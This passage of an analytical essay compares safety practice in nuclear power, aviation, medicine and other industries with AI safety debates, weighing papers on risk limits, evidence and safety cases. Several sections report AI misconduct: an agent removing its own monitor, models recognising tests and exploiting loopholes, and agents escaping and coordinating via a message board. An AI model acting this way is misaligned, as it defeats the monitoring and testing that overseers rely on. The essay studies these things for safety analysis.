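The evidence is good for reactors and airliners, where it agrees with the rules described earlier, but weaker for a claim about every sector. The paper is a preprint, and Touzet and colleagues do not explain how they chose the sectors or the sources. A severity score for a software flaw doesn't guarantee that a system will survive an attack. The submarine programme refuses to use probability estimates for certification because nobody can verify them, so "both" overstates what it does. One of the survey's examples of selective use, a study of fires in new lithium-ion batteries, is about informing a design, not certifying it.

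Chemicals and medicines, which the survey leaves out, fit less well. The EPA defines the worst case as a fixed scenario, but a facility's owner does not have to calculate its probability. In 2006 American regulators let the drug natalizumab back on the market and European regulators approved it for the first time. It can cause a rare brain infection, but they judged the benefit worth the risk under strict controls. For a drug that treats a serious disease, almost any harm is acceptable if it is rare enough.

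In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines and found a looser pattern, in which governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies must show that their products are safe enough, and outsiders inspect them. Natalizumab fits this pattern because the pattern leaves room for weighing benefits against harms.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

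Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, thought societies spent too much on preventing accidents that might never happen. Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he defended this view in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*. He argued that people learn by making mistakes, so a rule against any trial that might go wrong would stop them from doing anything new, and would have ruled out the steam engine.

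He also argued that possible dangers are endless compared with those that have occurred, and that guarding against all of them uses up the money and skill people need when something unexpected happens. He thought high safety costs also drive out small firms, which concentrates risk in large organisations that tend to respond late and all in the same way. He preferred to guard against only the most likely or worst dangers and to rely on resilience, the ability to recover, for the rest.

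Three Mile Island supports his view, because all the preparation for a large pipe break did little to help operators facing a small leak. The history of pesticides supports it too. Morone and Woodhouse report that beekeepers noticed dead bees soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s, and simple tests confirmed the cause. By the 1890s, orchardists were waiting to spray until the blossom was over. Learning about pesticides was slow and sometimes caused harm, but Morone and Woodhouse were surprised by how well it worked.

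The 737 MAX is evidence against Wildavsky's preference for resilience over anticipation. The industry corrected the error only after two crashes had killed 346 people, and Boeing could have avoided it by using a second angle-of-attack vane. In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky accepts that prevention is the better strategy if people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then act on that knowledge. Those conditions are too strict. TEPCO's engineers had calculated how high a tsunami might be but did not know when it would come, and they did not need to, because a high enough seawall would work whenever it came.

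Wildavsky never rejected prevention altogether. In his letter he calls the choice a matter of balance, and in *Searching for Safety* he accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His position is therefore close to that of Morone and Woodhouse, who want regulators to guard against the worst outcome first, test and monitor what they can, and tighten or relax the rules as they learn. The new rules for first human doses roughly follow this approach. They still rely on trial and error, but an error is likely to do much less harm.

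### Clarke's fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke found that Valdez, Alaska, where the Trans-Alaska pipeline ends, had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke calls plans that promise more than anyone could deliver "fantasy documents". He argues that their real purpose is to reassure the public and the organisation that produces them.

Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, recounts that the US Postal Service had a detailed plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war, and that members of Congress asked who would be left to write the letters. Clarke argues that such plans come to look credible because they are based on plans for more familiar events. Electricity companies know how to deal with storms, so they base their plans for a reactor accident on their plans for storms. But a reactor accident may require them to move hundreds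 of thousands of people, and their emergency workers may leave to look after their families. Clarke and Perrow studied the plans for the Shoreham nuclear station on Long Island and argued that unrealistic plans based on little or no experience help explain why such organisations fail to learn.

The tiny accident probability that the AEC's contractor produced reassured nobody, because the agency's own staff didn't believe it and the estimate stayed unpublished. It is therefore a weaker example of Clarke's theory than it first appears. The EPA's worst-case calculation is even harder to fit into the theory, because an owner who draws a circle around a chlorine tank and counts the people inside hasn't promised them anything.

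Clarke accepts that planning can help, and he discusses disasters in which realistic plans did. Guillén complains that Clarke's book is inconsistent about whether fantasy documents have no effect or make accidents worse by lowering people's guard. The cases suggest that a practical way to spot a fantasy document is to ask whether anyone has tried to prove its main assumption wrong. The government did this for emergency cooling when it drained a small reactor in Idaho. Boeing kept assuming that pilots would respond in four seconds, even after a test pilot took more than ten.

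Studying real accidents doesn't remove the problem. *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (Birkland, 2009) argues that reports written after a disaster are often fantasy documents too, because officials need to show that they have done something. The light that the owner of Three Mile Island installed after an earlier valve failure had a similar weakness. It showed that the owner had made a change, but not whether the valve was open or closed. The inquiry into the TGN1412 trial is a counterexample, since new guidance followed and a later trial of the same drug safely used the more cautious approach.

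### When a mere possibility deserves attention

For some feared failures, nobody can estimate a probability. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005), an article on nanotechnology, discusses when it is reasonable to act on such a possibility. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol and puts it to his head for fun, "it can be loaded" is clearly a good enough reason to stop him. But anyone can invent such warnings without limit, because almost any action could start a war through some chain of events.

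Hansson proposes two tests for rejecting weak warnings about a technology. The first is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. A brain implant might let someone control another person's behaviour, but it might also let a disabled person move again. If the two effects balance, the warning no longer counts against the technology, though this alone doesn't justify going ahead. The second test is to ask whether the harm would be just as plausible without the technology. People worry that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor, but any useful invention might do that, so it is a poor reason to single out nanotechnology.

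He gives three signs that a possibility that passes is serious: the technology is new, its effects have no clear limits in space or time, and it interferes with a complex system that is in balance. The feared pig virus has all three. Surgeons wanted to put living pig organs into people for months or years, an infection could have spread from person to person, and doctors would have suppressed the patients' immune systems. The virus also passes the test of alternative causes, because farmers and butchers handle pigs but don't carry living pig tissue inside their bodies.

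The test of opposite effects is a closer call, and the result depends on the date. In 1997 no pig organ could survive in a person for long, so the lives that transplants might save were almost as hypothetical as the epidemic. By late 2026 a patient had lived for a year with a pig kidney and researchers had still found no human infection, so the case for a complete halt would be much weaker now.

Hansson's criteria give little indication of how likely a harm is, and used alone they would miss some serious dangers, such as a false reading from an aircraft vane, because the fault is old and a crash is limited in space and time. Boeing didn't need the criteria, because it had failure data and a simulator. They are more useful where such evidence doesn't exist yet, as in 1997, and even then there are options besides going ahead and stopping. The FDA's conditions for resuming trials gave researchers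 a way to gather evidence about a harm that had been only a possibility.

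## What the comparison is said to show about AI safety

People who otherwise disagree about AI safety cite the same older industries, such as oil refining and aviation. Some use them to argue that AI companies are reckless. Others use them to argue that safety work should address the faults of existing systems instead of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes AI safety as the latest in a line of safety fields that includes aviation, nuclear power, medicines and cybersecurity. Engineers in those fields build in redundancy, watch for deviations early enough to correct them, and combine technical standards with rules that change as evidence comes in. The paper argues that extinction is a legitimate research subject but shouldn't dominate AI policy, and that treating AI as an exception would mean relearning hard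 lessons.

### What "safety" means in engineering and in AI

Part of the disagreement is about what "safe" means. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the common engineering meaning, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word has spread to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder harms, such as effects on people's moods. They call this "concept creep", a term from psychology. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children and now also covers adults who shun a colleague.

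Fearnley and Habli decline to call the change progress or regress. A broader meaning can lead developers to state which harms they have considered, but it can also overload the field. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine making the American workplace-safety agency responsible for discrimination and for retraining people who lost their jobs.

Extinction fits the older meaning of safety better than this account suggests, since an engineer who counts one bystander's death as a harm would presumably count everyone's. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also covers the loss of human autonomy and of the ability to create a meaningful future, which go beyond physical harm. The larger difference seems to be in the evidence. Engineers argue about a particular system in a particular place, while much of the writing on extinction concerns systems that nobody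 has built. Calling both kinds of work "safety" therefore doesn't make aviation's safety record evidence for both.

### Would a mature industry halt?

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025) makes the most direct comparison with industry. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, but it publishes this series as the opinions of individual authors. The writer, an engineer who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, places AI on a risk matrix, which ranks hazards by likelihood and severity. A well-run refinery accepts, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a given hazard will kill one person. The engineer takes the probability of extinction from AI from a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording, but personally thinks the danger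 is much greater. The engineer argues that a mature industry facing such a risk would halt until its most senior experts had greatly lowered the estimate.

The standard the engineer would like to meet comes from Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic-bomb project. Compton decided to leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would make extinction 10 to 100 times less likely, and that heavy investment in research on controlling AI would make it another 10 times less likely. Starting from 5%, the remaining risk would be between

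$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{20{,}000} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.05}{100} = \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

Even the lower figure is 17 times Compton's limit, and the engineer doubts that anyone can reach that limit.

The 5% figure is the weak point because it comes from a survey of opinions, whereas refinery engineers estimate risks from decades of failures and detailed models of the plant. The engineer concedes that there is no historical record and that traditional risk assessment "mostly" fails for the long-term effects of smarter-than-human AI. The matrix therefore shows what would follow if the experts were roughly right, but it isn't evidence that they are. Still, the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. If the survey overstated the danger a hundredfold, the risk would still be 1 in 2,000, which is more than a refinery accepts in a year for a single death.

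Mature industries also probably do not halt as readily as the engineer suggests. The FAA left the 737 MAX in service after estimating that it would have about 15 more fatal crashes without a fix, and TEPCO's managers responded to a tsunami calculation by asking for more study. The engineer acknowledges in a footnote that companies try almost anything to avoid a shutdown, "often including motivated reasoning". The FDA did stop trials over a pig virus that had infected nobody, but a regulator made that decision, and it affected early research involving about 100 patients, not an industry with large revenues.

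*We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI companies with American air traffic control. Its example of proper care is a crash report of nearly 200 pages, in which investigators traced a broken fan blade to metal fatigue and listed other cracked blades found on similar engines. This is excellent engineering, but the investigators were learning from an accident. According to the supplement, people can't do that with superintelligence because they get only one real try. Air traffic control is also an awkward model because the FAA had years of near misses in its own data before the collision over the Potomac.

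The supplement also claims that nobody could build superintelligence safely with current methods, however careful they were. If that is true, the case for stopping depends on the claim that there is only one try, and AI companies' carelessness is an additional complaint.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, think talk of existential risk has weakened safety standards. In their account of traditional practice, society decides how much risk it will bear, engineers turn this into a limit, and the developer must show that a system meets it. They trace the approach to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who suggested an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people a year for nuclear power. No government has settled such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety groups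 have filled the gap by citing speculative dangers and a race with China to justify adopting AI quickly, including in the armed forces.

They also object to how AI companies use engineering terms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. It is supposed to show that the system meets a limit set in advance, but Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help choose that limit. Officials may hear the familiar term and assume that the developer has done the usual checks. For instance, a developer might show that a model doesn't try to undermine its overseers without showing that it is reliable enough to help select military targets.

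The argument is strong on terminology but weaker on history. Khlaaf and Myers West write that the United States largely set its safety limits through broad democratic deliberation. Yet Atomic Energy Commission engineers decided for themselves which reactor accidents were credible, and aviation's one-in-a-billion limit rests partly on a convenient assumption by regulators. Their account fits Britain better. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a public inquiry into nuclear safety there led the regulator to publish how it decides which risks are tolerable.

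Fear of extinction doesn't by itself justify a looser limit. Suppose the 5% chance of extinction were spread evenly over 50 years. Each person's yearly risk of dying this way would be about 1 in 1,000, ten times Starr's upper limit, so anyone who believed the estimate and applied the limit would restrict AI more tightly. MIRI's engineer reaches that conclusion. The argument for building AI quickly also depends on the premise that a rival will build it first and do worse with it. Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism therefore applies to people who fear AI but race to build it, and much less to those who want everyone to stop.

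### Is everyday safety the same problem?

Another view is that extreme risk and everyday deployment pose the same problem. In both cases, a company has to decide who can stop a system, what evidence it needs before release, and what happens when an engineer objects and the sales team wants to launch. A company that can't answer these questions for a customer-service agent is unlikely to answer them for a more dangerous system. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this view, because OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert and its leaders didn't hear why the agents' message board mattered.

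Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) supply much of the evidence for this organisational view in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that somebody usually knew of the danger before a disaster, but incentives, haste or poor communication kept the organisation from acting. In their view, people often mistake these failures for freak accidents. They find the same pattern in AI. One American health system's software used the cost of past care to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients had received less care for the same conditions, so the software underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been worried about bias.

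Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk from hypothetical future inventions, especially when those questions draw attention away from real systems. This position is hard to reconcile with the history of the industries they cite. The AEC's first committee discussed where to put reactors when every reactor was still a future invention, and it was right to do so.

The opposite objection is that good habits won't be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby report that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that engineers can't get it by trying harder with everyday methods. MIRI's engineer mostly doubts that anyone could limit the damage from a hostile superintelligence. The two problems therefore seem to share an organisational solution, clear authority to stop a system, but not a technical one. A test that is good enough for a shopping assistant may be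 worthless for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

### What one reactor study can show

A draft essay on AI by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon cited the Reactor Safety Study as a successful prediction because it got several details of the Three Mile Island accident right before any nuclear accident had happened. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a 2013 inquiry for MIRI, checked this claim as part of a project on whether people can know in advance what to do about AI. It found the case had little relevance because many people were already worried about reactor accidents, the subject was highly specialised, and the study made a huge number of small predictions rather than a few prominent ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon had already dropped the passage, partly because they hadn't had time to check it.

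The point about small predictions is a good warning. The study fills 21 volumes, so a reader who searches it after an accident will probably find something similar. But its ranking of small leaks above large pipe breaks was prominent, went against regulators' priorities and turned out to matter. The first reason is also weaker now, since many people worry about AI. The second reason is the strongest, because Rasmussen's team knew how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has comparable figures for AI. However, the inquiry was about forecasting a technology long before it exists, so it offers little evidence on whether a company should search for faults in an agent it already runs.

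### Waiting for evidence

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's first AI safety bill, he said that policy must rest on empirical evidence and science. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond to him and to several researchers with similar views. They accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that demanding too much of it before acting can make it harder to get. The available evidence depends on what companies disclose and what researchers find easy to measure. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had happened. A government may never get proof of harm if it waits for that proof before requiring such reports.

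This argument is stronger than the historical examples offered with it. Casper and colleagues point out that nine successful flights made engineers overconfident before the space shuttle Challenger exploded. Nine flights without a loss rule out only failure rates above 28% per flight, so the record should not have reassured anyone. But as Kroll and colleagues note, some people at NASA and its contractors already knew that cold could make the seals fail. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics in 1965. By then the US surgeon general had linked smoking to lung cancer based on observed deaths. In both cases people ignored or denied evidence they had, so neither case shows what to do when there is no evidence.

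Casper and colleagues criticize, among others, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". They proposed classifying the risks, studying how much AI adds to each, classifying the possible policies, and planning when to use each. Casper and colleagues find these steps too vague to act on. They also object that five of the article's authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. A note that some authors had unlisted affiliations was later added to the article. Such ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

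The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The 2024 article also called for incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no particular role in either. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. The two groups differ mainly over how soon the government should require companies to provide that evidence.

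Casper and colleagues quote the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI is "not meaningful" because there are no past data. The Reactor Safety Study is a partial counterexample, because its team estimated the chance of a core melt from data on smaller failures. The lack of such data undermines an estimate for AI, but this problem is slightly different from the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and researchers can reduce it.

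Narayanan and Kapoor, like Wildavsky, prefer resilience. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give examples of resilience measures, such as strengthening critical infrastructure and helping institutions respond to new threats. They expect other precautions to fail sometimes, so they treat resilience as one layer among several. Resilience can't help with a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover.

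Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. They describe the dilemma without recommending a policy. A sensible response is to ask how easily each decision could be reversed. Legislators can repeal a reporting rule that proves useless, but a company can't recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

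### No specification

Engineers write down what an autopilot must do and check the software against it. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a general language model, and its developer doesn't know everywhere customers will use it. This is a strong reason not to certify a model as safe in general. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that aviation regulators have no test for a "generic" vehicle, because the requirements depend on what the vehicle is for.

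The difference between AI and aircraft counts less against hazard analysis than against verification, the check that a system meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. The accidents came from safety requirements that didn't cover the hazards, as with MCAS. A hospital that installs a language model can still ask what would happen if the model invented a dose or left out an allergy. For a model with no fixed use, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest analysing a set of representative uses. The difference therefore rules out verification, which aviation does best, but still allows hazard analysis, where aviation has had its worst failures.

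### No failure rates for the parts

The lack of failure rates for AI weakens a company's claim that the risk is tiny as much as a critic's claim that it is 10%. Kroll and colleagues add that even good failure rates can mislead because accidents can happen without any part failing, as Leveson also argues.

Engineers can sometimes do without the missing number. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, simple programs that check a complicated system's actions and block dangerous ones. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden bank transfer in a share $a$ of its tasks, and the guard misses a share $g$ of those attempts. The share of tasks that end in a forbidden transfer is

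$$a \times g \le g$$

If the guard misses 1 attempt in 1,000, no more than 1 task in 1,000 can end badly, even if the agent tries every time. The bank needs a failure rate only for the guard, which is simple enough to analyse.

The calculation assumes that the guard stays equally reliable whatever the agent does. But an agent can work against its guard in a way that a pump can't work against its safety valve. In October 2026, one of OpenAI's agents removed its own monitor. The guard therefore has to run where the agent can't reach it. Even then, it blocks only the actions that somebody thought to forbid.

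### Designs that change within months

AI companies replace their models often. Last year's incidents may therefore not resemble next year's, which is a reason not to rely on observed failures. Hazard analyses also go out of date sooner, because they depend on assumptions about what the system can do. Bengio and colleagues' report came out in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025, so by July it was already missing the year's most informative incident.

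Heavy use partly makes up for the short time each model is in service. If a model handles 10 million tasks a month for four months without a serious failure, the bound used for aircraft rules out failure rates above 3 in 40 million, or about 1 in 13 million tasks. The fleet of 5,000 airliners in the earlier example would need almost three years to fly 40 million hours. Companies can therefore learn about fairly rare failures quickly, if they look for them and the new model is similar enough to the old one for the lessons to apply. But four months without a serious failure provide almost no evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in the technology's history.

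### Systems that may recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Suppose a model passes $n$ tests, recognises a share $q$ of them, and always behaves well when it does. Only the unrecognised tests reveal how it behaves in use, so the highest failure rate compatible with the results is about

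$$\frac{3}{(1-q)\,n}$$

With 3,000 tests and no recognition, this is 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, it is 1 in 100, and at 99% it is 1 in 10. The tester usually doesn't know $q$, so a clean result may be much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

MIRI's engineer compares this with a flat spare tyre, a hidden failure that a driver discovers only in an emergency. Training a model to pass tests for deception could make it honest, or it could make it better at passing them, which would turn a visible fault into a hidden one. The FAA limits how likely a hidden fault may be, and mechanics can find one by inspecting the part, but researchers can't yet inspect a model's intentions with similar confidence.

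Volkswagen created a version of this problem when it programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models during real work, so operating records become more valuable. Recognising a test can also distort alarming results, because a model that takes a contrived scenario for a game might do things in it that it would never do for a customer. Critics of AI safety experiments can therefore cite the difference between behaviour in tests and in real work as easily as the researchers who run them.

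### Harm that nobody can undo

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that today's fixes won't work for superintelligence by pointing to aviation, where early inspections grew into strict rules through decades of learning from failures. That was possible because each crash left investigators, other aircraft and a public that wanted answers, none of which would remain after human extinction. The prospect of irreversible harm is therefore the best reason to study failures before they happen, but it also makes such studies hard to trust. Regulators corrected their focus on large pipe breaks after Three Mile Island, but nobody could make a similar correction after a fatal mistake about superintelligence.

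The main question is whether smaller failures will come before the large one and resemble it. If they do, people can learn from them gradually, as Kasirzadeh hopes. But if a system behaves well until it is too powerful for anyone to stop, people will learn the wrong lesson from its earlier behavior. The agents of July 2026 escaped and cooperated long before they could have resisted a shutdown. This is mild evidence for the more hopeful view, though it doesn't rule out that a more capable system would wait.

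### Which practices transfer

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, including weapons. Critics say the two are too different, since software is hard to detect, private companies control it and governments disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. For example, it would be useful to learn that nuclear inspections wouldn't work for software. This is true, but it means that almost no finding could count against the comparison, so each nuclear practice proposed for AI needs a stated condition under which it would work.

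| Practice | What it needs | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A particular use in known surroundings | Khlaaf and Myers West reject general assessments of a model, while Bloomfield and Rushby would analyse representative uses |
| Near-miss reports | Reports before anyone is hurt, and somebody with the power to act | If Anyone Builds It denies that people can learn superintelligence by trial and error |
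| Guards and layers of protection | A guard that engineers can check and the agent can't alter | MIRI's engineer doubts that anything would hold back a hostile superintelligence |
| Safety cases | A specific use, and a limit on risk that the developer didn't choose | Khlaaf and Myers West object to the versions AI companies use |
| Calculated accident probabilities | Data on each step, and some check for causes the model leaves out | Kroll and colleagues distrust multiplied failure rates, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates for human-level AI |

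Near-miss reporting has the widest support. Kasirzadeh wants a confidential database modelled on aviation's, and Hatz's review includes proposals that companies decide in advance which events they must report. Even if superintelligence allows only one try, the reports are worth having because they could show that current controls don't work.

Safety cases could transfer to AI if somebody other than the developer tries to find flaws in them. Bloomfield and Rushby worry most about complacency and about reviewers who look only for supporting evidence. They propose writing doubts into the case and requiring the developer to answer each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. Such doubts should target claims like Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. The method still leaves large gaps for a general model, because red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad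 behaviour, gives very low confidence by itself.

The most disputed practice is halting work over a failure that hasn't happened. The closest precedent is the FDA's 1997 hold on pig-tissue trials, which worked partly because sponsors knew what they had to do to end it. MIRI's engineer would end a halt only when people can build superintelligence safely, which might mean being able to predict an artificial mind's behaviour and change its motives. Nobody yet knows how to test for that. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose acting on speculative estimates at all, and Khlaaf and Myers West would let democratic institutions set the acceptable level of risk, whatever technologists prefer.
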